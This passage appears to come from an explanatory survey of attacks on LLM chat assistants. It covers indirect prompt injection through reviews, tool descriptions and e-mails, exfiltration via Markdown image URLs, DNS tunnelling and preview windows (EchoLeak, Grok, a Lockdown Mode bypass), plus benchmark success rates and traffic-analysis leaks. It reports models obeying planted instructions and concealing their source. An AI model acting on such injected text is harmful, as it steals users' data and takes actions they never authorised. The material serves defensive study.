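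An attacker who gains access to someone's session can sometimes change it too. mdpsec's *One Public Share Link Unlocks Full Takeover* (2026) describes an AI chat product at a major American news publication. One public share link allegedly let a stranger read and delete all of the link owner's conversations and plant fake messages in them. The report is self-published and does not name the publication, so its claims are hard to check. If they are accurate, a stranger could have put a false answer into a conversation the user had good reason to trust.

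### What each remedy closes

Operators can protect stored conversation in four direct ways, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Remedy | Imitated turns | History altered by the client | Poisoned memory | Exposed session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History kept on the server | no | yes | no | no |
| Signed records | no | yes, if the signature covers the whole conversation | only notes that someone edits directly in storage | may reveal planted messages, but does not stop reading |
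| Source labels on memories | no | no | partly | no |
| User review | no | no | partly | no |

Keeping the history on the server is the simplest way to stop visitors from forging it, because the browser then sends only the new message. The server still has to check that the conversation belongs to the sender, or a visitor could continue someone else's chat. Storing many people's conversations in one place also makes a flaw like Parameter's more damaging.

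An operator who wants to leave the history in the browser can sign it instead. After turn t, the server calculates

σₜ = MAC(k; account, conversation, t, u₁, r₁, …, uₜ, rₜ)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can feasibly calculate without the secret key k. The browser returns the history with its code, and the server rejects it if the two don't match. The code has to cover all the messages in order. If every message had its own separate code, a visitor could delete the refusals or bring in replies from another chat.

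Even if the conversation is correctly signed, a visitor can send back an older version with its valid signature and retry a failed step without the failure appearing in the history. To prevent this, the server has to remember which turn is the latest, so it can't leave the whole record to the browser.

A signature proves who produced a record, but the content can still be hostile. Another of Tenable's attacks on ChatGPT used the separate system that ChatGPT relied on for browsing. Hostile text from a web page could get into that system's answer, which ChatGPT then read as part of the conversation. A signature on the answer would have been valid, because the browsing system really had written it.

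Source labels help protect memory by recording where the content of each note came from. They have to reflect everything the model had read when it wrote the note, since a summary of a hostile page still carries the attacker's content even when the model words it. If this rule were applied strictly, most notes from a chat with web search would count as untrusted.

Labels work best when software enforces them, for example by leaving notes based on web pages out of any conversation where the model can issue refunds. If the label is only text in the context, the model may ignore it. Tenable's link attack would get past even an enforced label, because its message appears to come from the user.

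User review means showing people a note before the system saves it, or letting them inspect and delete notes later. Ann would probably have rejected a note that routed her refunds through an unfamiliar website. But a harmful note may look harmless, and people may stop reading the confirmations. The screen also has to show the exact text the system stores. Tenable found a formatting bug in ChatGPT that hid instructions from the user while the model could still read them.

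None of these remedies stops imitated turns, because the record correctly shows that the user sent the message containing them. The operator can limit the damage by having software check important facts at their source. If the shop's refund tool looks up the approval in the order system, a forged approval in the chat does not affect the payment.

Exposed sessions need the usual protections for private data on the web. The server should check who owns a conversation on every request, keep private responses out of shared caches and give each container only the permissions it needs.

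## Tools and retrieved content

In indirect prompt injection, the assistant itself fetches the attacker's text, so the attacker doesn't need access to the history, the memory or the session. The customer and the shop are both honest, and the attacker never opens the customer's chat and may never learn who the customer was.

### From a question to an action

Suppose a logged-in customer asks the shop's assistant whether a certain kettle is loud.

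1. The model writes a search request for reviews of the kettle, and the application runs it.
2. The search returns five reviews. One of them has a remark about noise, followed by instructions addressed to the assistant.
3. The application adds all five reviews to the context as a tool result and calls the model again.
4. The model continues from there. If it follows the planted instructions, it may recommend a fraudulent website or request a refund that the customer never wanted.

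The application then carries out the refund request, because a request prompted by the review looks the same as one prompted by the customer. Both come from the model, in the customer's session and with that session's permissions. A stranger with no account at the shop can therefore act on a customer's order.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect injection. They write that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications of their own. The demonstrations are qualitative, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

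The hostile text can arrive in several ways. An attacker can publish it on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a system to retrieve it, perhaps after pushing the page up the search results. Bing Chat could also read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that it picked up instructions that a person looking at the page couldn't see. An attacker can also send the text by e-mail, which lets them choose the victim. Users can deliver the text themselves by copying a passage with hidden instructions from a website and pasting it into a chat.

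Greshake and colleagues noted that some systems of the time filtered user input but not retrieved text. Even a filter on retrieved text can miss an injection, since the attacker can encode the instructions or hide them in an image. The attacker can also split the attack into stages, starting with a short text whose only instruction is to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

They also observed that an attacker might not have to script the details. Given only a goal, a model might work out which searches to run or how to persuade the user. A more capable model could then need fewer instructions from the attacker, so the risk would grow unless the model also became more resistant to attack.

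### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. A program has permissions that its user lacks, and the user gets the program to misuse them. The standard example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. Suppose the compiler has permission to write to a file of billing records that ordinary users can't change. A user names that file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the records. Engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of a user who lacks it.

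The remedy is to make the compiler use the user's permissions whenever it opens a file the user named. This works because the compiler's code can track where each file name came from.

The shop's assistant is in a similar position. The reviewer has no right to look up orders or issue refunds, but the assistant can do both. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection this way rather than as a form of code injection, with the important difference that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". When the model writes a refund request, everything in the context can affect it. No part of the request reliably shows whether the customer's message or the review led to it, so the software can't look up whose permissions to apply.

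An operator can still apply the old remedy more coarsely. David C cites a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the shop's software would switch off refunds and order lookups as soon as a stranger's review entered the context, and keep them off while it stayed there. A customer who asked about kettle reviews and then wanted a refund would have to start a new chat. This inconvenience explains why an operator might prefer to rely on the model's judgement.

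David C advises operators to plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. Include Security gave much the same warning about users. With retrieval, the warning also applies to anyone who can write something the assistant might read.

### Is the weakness structural?

The argument behind David C's doubt that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection has five premises.

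1. The model receives instructions and outside content as one sequence of tokens, and the markers that separate them are tokens too.
2. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, and no separate mechanism decides which passages may act as instructions.
3. Outside content has to influence the output, because a summary that didn't depend on the e-mail would be useless.
4. The model therefore has to judge, from what it learned in training, which passages to obey and which to use only as information.
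5. A learned judgement will be wrong on some inputs, and attackers are free to search for those inputs.

If all five are true, some hostile text will always get through.

The comparison with SQL injection mainly supports the premise that no separate mechanism exists. A database engine executes commands and stores or compares data, so parameterised queries only have to enforce a distinction the engine already makes. David C gives a second example from hardware, where some ARM processors tag each part of memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no such distinction to enforce.

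The need for outside content to influence the output seems harder to avoid, even with a new kind of model. Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the setup steps in a printer manual or a request in a colleague's e-mail. The same sentence can be a legitimate task in one e-mail and an attack in another, depending on who sent it and what the user meant. Perfectly labeling outside content would help, but the model would still have to decide how much of that content the user wanted it to act on.

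The argument is weaker at the end, where it shows that some successful attack exists, but not that attackers can find it easily or that it does much damage. It also describes current models, and a future design might keep the two kinds of text apart. Someone who accepts every premise can still reply that training makes successful attacks rarer and that system design limits what they achieve.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The model has to resist the attacker's malicious instructions while still completing the legitimate task. Developers can also mark outside content more clearly, which David C agrees makes injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can always reword an instruction.

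He prefers to use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. If the refund tool can only pay the card that the customer used, a successful injection can cause an unwanted refund but can't send the money to the attacker.

Getting a model to ask the user before an important action depends partly on training and partly on design. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy on when to stop for approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

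The workplace test was designed around confusing situations, so its results are only indirect evidence about injection. The policy also reaches the model as instructions in its context, so whether the model follows it depends on the same learned judgement the model applies to everything else there. An approval step that software enforces wouldn't have that weakness, although the user could still approve the wrong action.

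David C and the optimists disagree less than they seem to. He accepts that operators can reduce the likelihood and impact of injection, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. He is worried partly because of what happened with SQL injection. It had a complete remedy, but so few websites had used it that, by his account, the problem peaked around 2010, more than ten years after people first described it. Prompt injection has no such remedy, and companies are building language models into most kinds of application.

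### What tools add to reading

Hostile text can cause a model that only reads and summarises to mislead its user. If the model also has tools, the same text can do more harm, and the tools give attackers another entry point that is easy to miss.

The model can use a tool only if the context describes it. The application lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and the model chooses from this list. If the operator wrote all the tools, the descriptions are as trustworthy as the system prompt. But operators also connect tools from other companies, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The maker of such a tool then writes part of the context for every conversation.

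A hostile product review works only if a customer asks about that product, whereas a hostile tool description is in the context before the customer types anything. The model could follow instructions in the description without calling the tool. For example, a currency converter's description could include instructions about the order tool, and the model could follow them without converting any currency. The tool's maker can also change the description after the operator has checked it, unless the application keeps its own fixed copy.

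Tools also let one piece of hostile text affect a series of actions within a single turn, because the model can make many tool calls before the user sees a reply or has a chance to object. For example, a hostile review can lead the model to look up an order and then use details from the order record to request a refund. In a staged injection, the model can fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the plan after planting the first text.

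Willison calls the most dangerous combination of features the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the model send out the private data. Removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft. For example, suppose an assistant reads strangers' reviews and looks up orders, but can send information only to the customer. A malicious review could still make it give a wrong answer, but couldn't make it send the order to the reviewer.

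The three features are hard to keep apart in practice. The shop's order records are private, but they include gift notes that another person wrote, so a single lookup brings in both private data and untrusted content. An inbox also combines the two, because it holds private messages and anyone can add to it. If the assistant can also send e-mail, one connected account supplies all three features. Greshake and colleagues described how an injection could spread between such assistants like a computer worm, with each one reading the hostile message and sending it on. Outward channels can also be hard to spot. In Check Point's demonstration against ChatGPT, the channel was an internal service for installing software.

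The trifecta covers only data theft, so a system that lacks one of its parts can still be vulnerable to other attacks. To trigger an unauthorized refund, an attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that moves money. A rival seller who wants the assistant to recommend a different kettle doesn't need the tool, because a misleading answer is enough.

### What later turns add

Indirect injection can happen without dialogue, but a conversation makes it easier, mainly by keeping the hostile text in the context and giving the system more reasons to retrieve content.

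Hostile text that has no effect at first can work later, once the customer has mentioned an address, connected another account or asked for something that fits the planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues noted that a model can gather enough about someone during a chat to write a convincing personal scam. The attacker could not have known those details when writing the review, but doesn't need them because the model has them from the chat.

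The application determines how long the text stays in the history. If it removes the reviews after the model has answered, the planted instructions disappear too, unless the model repeated them in its reply or saved them to memory. Operators have a reason to keep tool results, because doing so makes follow-up questions cheaper to answer and the answers more accurate.

Each new retrieval is another chance to bring in something hostile. Suppose that one review in a thousand contains an injection and that every question retrieves five new reviews. After one question, the chance that the context contains an injection is

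1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

After ten questions it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

This assumes that hostile reviews are scattered at random. An attacker who writes a review to match popular questions would do better.

Follow-up questions can also strengthen an injection that has already worked. In their Bing experiments, Greshake and colleagues found that the model might run further searches for evidence to support the injected claims. They suggest that a user question such as "why do you say so?" may have triggered those searches. A user who doubts the answer and asks for sources can therefore get the same false claim with more support.

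A test that varied only the number of turns would also need to record whether the harm came from the original text or from content retrieved by a later search.

### How often injections succeed now

Many of the most recent attack success rates come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, a security testing company. Its benchmark for OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from contests Gray Swan held in the first months of 2026. The attacks hide instructions in content that an agent encounters while it writes code, calls tools or operates a computer. They try to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make payments. The set is fixed, so the attacks don't adapt to the model under test. The main result is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful goals.

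Anthropic also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model.

| Model | Gray Swan results from | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
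| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier, quoting Anthropic | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% within 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, so the two companies' versions of the test, or their settings, must differ. Astra's 8.5% is therefore not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Comparing each model with Sol is somewhat safer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one test, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, and a difference in safeguards could change the comparison.

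Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, though less so than if the attempts were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others, as with repeated jailbreak attempts.

Newer models have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate misuse tests, it also refused malicious requests less often than the other models, so a model can improve at resisting injected instructions while becoming less likely to refuse its own user.

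An online shop would probably run a cheaper model than these. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic built for quick, repetitive work. This improvement doesn't make small models as safe as large ones. In the results Schneier quotes, the other versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust than Sol.

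OpenAI's internal results look better than its external ones. In GPT-Red's automated tests of indirect attacks, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rates of 27.0% and 8.5% would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt if attempts were independent, a 3.5-fold improvement. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra was trained against attacks of the same kind. Gray Swan's test is therefore a better indication of how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

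Tests that use known attacks lose their value as models improve. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 for covering only one attack route, connectors to other services, and for using attacks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI has since retired its connector test because recent models almost always pass it.

Adaptive attackers can succeed far more often than a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes tests of adaptive attacks in several settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

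The setting matters for newer models too. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. When the model was used as a browser agent, which reads and operates websites, 31.5% of attempts succeeded if it reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5%. An operator relying only on the benchmark would have underestimated the risk to a browser agent without safeguards by a factor of about sixty.

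Anthropic reports no successful attacks on its browser agent running Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios can't show that the true rate is zero. If they were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for situations that the tests left out.

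Adaptive tests are realistic for indirect injection even though the attacker often can't see the victim's chat, because the attacker can refine the attack in their own chats first. For example, anyone can open an account at an online shop, post a review of a kettle, ask the shop's assistant about the kettle, and rewrite the review until the attack works, all before a victim encounters it.

The shop can't count attempts in the usual way, because each customer who asks about the kettle makes an attempt on the attacker's behalf. If a planted review succeeds 0.2% of the time and the assistant retrieves it for 10,000 customers, the review will mislead about 20 of them. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, it would mislead 470. Better training accounts for that difference, and the permissions the shop gives its assistant determine what happens to the remaining 20 customers.

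## How replies leak data and cause actions

At the output stage, an attack can do harm through four channels: text that a person reads, text that a program interprets, tool calls that take actions, and the pattern of network traffic that carries the reply.

### The four exits

A chat reply can include anything in the context, such as earlier messages or an order record that the assistant looked up at turn 2, and it reaches the customer within seconds. If the shop instead had a model summarise each e-mail in a single call, the summary might sit in a file for hours before a clerk opened it, and anyone could check it in the meantime. Most chat products stream the reply, showing each piece as the model produces it. A filter that needs the whole reply then finishes checking after the customer has read most of the text, unless the application holds the text back.

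The chat window also interprets the reply. Models often write in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, links and images. This markup has no effect in a plain text file, but when a chat window shows an image, the browser requests it from the address in the reply without asking the user. If the model has put an order number in that address, whoever runs the server receives that number.

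An image URL can carry far more data than the e-mail sorter's label, which carried at most three bits. If the URL can use 64 different characters, each one carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so 1,000 characters carry 750 bytes. That is enough for a customer's name, address and recent orders, and the next reply can include another image URL with more data.

Some programs run what the model wrote. If the shop inserts replies into its web page as raw HTML, a reply that contains a script will run in the customer's browser, with the customer's login. If the shop pastes the model's text into a database command, it allows SQL injection. Developers can use the usual remedies, which are to display the script as text and to use a parameterised query. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends treating all model output as untrusted and allowing only a safe subset of Markdown or a fixed data format. A staff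 page that displays single-shot summaries can have the same fault, but a chat also lets the attacker see how the page handled one reply before trying the next.

Tool calls can also leak data, even when they only fetch something. In a live chat, the application may run a refund call mid-turn, before the customer sees any text, whereas if a model drafts a list of refunds overnight, a clerk can remove a wrong one before paying.

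Asking the user to approve outgoing data helps only if the system recognises that data is going out. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT did not. OpenAI had blocked most internet connections from the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. The gap was in DNS, the system that looks up internet names, according to it-daily's *ChatGPT sandbox bypassed via DNS tunneling*. A lookup can travel to a server run by the name's owner, carrying data in the name itself. A single malicious prompt could leak the user's messages and uploaded files this way. The model operated as if its container couldn't send anything out, so it "did not recognize that behavior as an external data transfer", as Check Point told The Hacker News (2026), and the user saw no warning. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

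Of the ways a reply can leak data, developers are least likely to notice its traffic pattern, because their code doesn't explicitly write anything to it. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not how much data is sent or when. A streamed reply therefore reveals a series of sizes and waiting times to an observer, while a result sent in one piece reveals only one of each.

### EchoLeak, from an e-mail to an image

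In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. An outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one e-mail, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

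Aim Security, an AI security company, benefits from such findings, but Microsoft confirmed this one by fixing it. Aim reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw against real victims.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from its discoverers' published account but do not reproduce the attack themselves. The e-mail was worded like an ordinary request to its human recipient, so it got past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents.

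In the processing stage, the model followed the e-mail's instructions. It picked out sensitive details from the context, wrote them into a web address and did not mention the e-mail in its answer.

Copilot normally removed external links from replies, but its filter missed a form of Markdown in which the address is written separately from the link text. The attacker had the model use this form for an image, which the chat window then tried to load automatically. The browser could load content only from domains listed in Copilot's content security policy, and the attacker's server was not listed. But a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the stolen data to the attacker.

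| Stage | Possible check | What happened | If the check had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | injection classifier | it let the e-mail through | the model would never have read the e-mail |
| Input | keeping outside mail away from internal files | Copilot put both in one context | the instructions and the secrets would not have met |
| Processing | the model's own judgement | it followed the instructions | the employee would have got an ordinary answer |
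| Output | removal of external links | the filter missed one form | the reply would have contained no address to load or click |
| Output | list of allowed domains | a permitted service forwarded the request | the image would not have loaded, but a link could still have leaked data if clicked |

Any one of these checks would have stopped the automatic leak. The output checks would also stop other attacks that send data out by the same route, however the hostile text gets in. Keeping outside mail away from internal files stops a narrower range of attacks. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table of defences marks the same measure as failing to prevent a zero-click leak. Both claims can be right, because the measure blocks this e-mail but not, say, hostile text that a colleague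 has copied into an internal document. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so the table rests on their reasoning about how the defences should work.

Their claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system is doubtful. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

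The attack needs only one question from the employee, but the attacker can steal more if the conversation is long.

### A correct reply with a private link

Suppose an employee asks when a project's next milestone is due. The assistant gives the right date and links to "this document" for details, but the link's address contains a password from another file. The employee is satisfied, and a judge that rates only the wording would label the reply safe.

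Whether private data in a link is a leak depends on which data the address contains and who finally receives it. The shop's tracking links have to contain order numbers, but the same order number in an address on a stranger's server would be a leak. The customer might see identical words on the screen in both cases, since the visible text doesn't show what data the address contains or who receives it.

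Checking the domain is not enough if a trusted service forwards requests, as the Teams service did. Scanning the address for names or card numbers is also weak, because the model can encode them. Reddy and Gujral list this kind of detector as failing against a zero-click leak.

Under a stricter rule, the model can choose addresses but not compose them. The application could accept only links that existed before the conversation, such as those in the shop's catalogue. This prevents most leaks, but an attacker who runs several of the permitted pages can still learn something from which one the model chooses, and can learn more with each turn. A choice among 32 pages carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so leaking it would take eleven replies with one link each, provided the victim's browser loaded every address.

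### Lockdown Mode and the exits it missed

Data can leak through an assistant's tools as well as through links. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an August attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions, which a text filter can't read. Grok decrypts them with its own code tool, and they return to the context as that tool's result. The instructions then lead Grok to send the user's chat data to the attacker through a tool that can reach the internet, without a click or a warning.

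Adversa AI sells security software for agents. It withheld the working attack text, which is responsible but makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. It says it told xAI in June and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. It mainly advises restricting tool calls whose arguments come from fetched or decoded content. That makes sense for this attack, because an input filter has nothing readable to examine, but the leak still requires an outgoing call.

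OpenAI took this approach further by switching off many of the routes through which data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February as an optional setting for organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Ordinary software enforces the limits. Browsing uses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT can't show images in ordinary replies or retrieve them from the web. Agent Mode, the Deep Research feature and file downloads are off, and code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor can't use the network.

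Lockdown Mode doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* gives the example of an uploaded file whose hidden instructions could still cause a wrong answer. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before, and the coding tool Codex keeps its network access. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything an attacker might be able to see. It also says the setting doesn't guarantee that data won't leak.

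OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. Willison (2026) points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. Both views can be right if few users face such an attacker, but users who connect their e-mail to ChatGPT may not know whether they do.

In November 2026, Check Point reported a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can write a web page and show a preview of it. Because such a page may contain hostile code, OpenAI ran it in an isolated frame that couldn't read ChatGPT's stored login data and needed permission to contact outside servers. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a pop-up window, but a second frame inside the page could still open one. The new window was outside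 the isolated frame, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions didn't apply to it.

An attacker could use the flaw by building a customised version of ChatGPT and getting the victim to chat with it. According to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*, the older desktop app opened such windows without the user doing anything, so chatting was enough to send the user's messages to the attacker. The window could also show a fake update or, in some cases, help the attacker replace the main window with a fake login page. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer works.

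Check Point sells security products, and its advice that companies "look beyond model security" suits its business. The advice also fits this case, since the faulty permissions were in the application around the model. Blocking the ways data can leave still helps, because the attacker had to find a flaw in the preview once the easier routes were closed. But a list of disabled features covers only the routes that somebody thought of, and a preview window doesn't look like a way to send data.

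### What an observer learns from encrypted traffic

Some leaks need no hostile text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who can watch an encrypted chat, but not decrypt it, can often tell its topic. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or another customer on a café's Wi-Fi.

The encryption that websites use hides the content but preserves its length:

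size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

where C is a small constant. When a service streams a reply, each packet may hold a single token, so the packet sizes reveal the lengths of the tokens in order. The gaps between packets show how fast the model produced them. Answers to similar questions tend to leave similar patterns.

McDonald and Bar Or, who work for Microsoft, tested 28 models from several companies. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only packet size and timing, and tested the classifiers on 20 unseen versions.

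The reported score combines precision, the share of flagged chats that are about the topic, with recall, the share of chats about the topic that the classifier flags. Perfect separation scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives this figure as above 98%, but its table shows only 13 models at 98% or more.) The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

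In real traffic, a given sensitive topic would be much rarer than in this test. With one such chat for every 10,000 others,

precision = R / (R + 10,000 × F)

where R is recall and F is the share of unrelated chats that the classifier flags by mistake. McDonald and Bar Or calculate that on 17 models, an observer could catch 20% of the target chats with 100% precision.

That result is less certain than it sounds. For several models, McDonald and Bar Or's table gives a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a test of about that size. Such a test can't rule out a true rate of one false alarm in 800, and at that rate the precision at 20% recall would be under 2%. They advise reading these projections conservatively.

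They tested only single questions, so the leak comes from streaming and does not require a dialogue, but they expect longer conversations to reveal more. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of replies about the topic and 0.1% of other replies. If an observer judges one reply, about 2% of flags are correct. If the observer waits for at least two flags in a ten-turn chat, the classifier catches 62% of the chats about the topic, and about 58% of the chats it identifies are correct. These figures assume that all ten replies concern the topic and that the errors are independent. Errors within one chat are probably related, so the real gain would be smaller.

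The study is also limited to one topic, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model under controlled conditions. Ordinary network noise and more varied traffic could make the attack harder, but more training data made it more accurate on the one model where the researchers tested this.

They tested three countermeasures, and none removed the leak. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that was unusually resistant to them.

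| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | hides sizes but not timing |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in larger steps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

For most other models McDonald and Bar Or simulated, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Batching isn't always enough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time and the attack still scored 84% against it. They think adding random text probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, although better classifiers could change that.

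OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some other companies declined to, and several never replied.

An operator can also turn streaming off and send each reply in one piece, but users then wait longer, and the total length and response time remain visible. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which found that the response time can reveal how many tokens a model produced, and from that the language it was translating into. A translation tool that handles one text per call, without chat, has this leak too.

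## The user's trust

An assistant's false reply does harm only when the user acts on it, for example by typing in a card number, opening a link or letting a payment go ahead. Trust here means acting on what the assistant says without an independent check. It differs from liking the assistant, because a customer can enjoy the chat and still look up the shop's refund policy, or find the assistant irritating and follow its link anyway. It also differs from the model's tendency to accept users' claims. Eve exploits that tendency, rather than a user's trust, when she poses as Bob to get his security token.

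Trusting the assistant is usually reasonable, because a customer who had to phone the shop to confirm every answer would have no use for it. This trust becomes a weakness when an attacker has supplied the answer, because the customer still doesn't check it.

In the online shop, a trusting customer might disclose more than the task requires, such as a date of birth. They might act on a harmful reply, such as by opening a link to a fraudulent website. Or they might approve an action they should have refused, such as a payment to a stranger's account. In each case the customer takes the last step, and a filter that searches for hostile instructions will not flag a reply such as "yes".

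### What people tell a chatbot

When users disclose personal information to a chatbot, the attacker can be the chatbot's operator. Anyone can write a system prompt and publish a customised chatbot, and OpenAI's store alone has more than three million of them. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an operator could learn about users just by having the chatbot ask them.

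The researchers built twelve chatbots by combining four system prompts with three open models, one from Mistral and two sizes of Llama 3. They randomly assigned each of 502 paid volunteers to one chatbot. The volunteers chose their own topics and knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, software counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers.

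| Chatbot | What the system prompt asked for | Personal data obtained | People who provably gave false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | ordinary conversation | least, mostly close to none | 3 |
| Direct | open requests for personal data | most | 16 |
| User-benefit | help first, then a request | about as much as direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | help, sympathy, other people's stories and a promise of confidentiality, along with a request | less than direct, more than benign | 4 |

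The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most information, but volunteers expressed discomfort in 34% of the direct conversations and 19% of the user-benefit ones. One said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, and volunteers rated it as trustworthy as the benign one. Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy, although it ranked third of four in the amount of information collected. Their judgment makes sense if the attacker wants true answers from people who suspect nothing.

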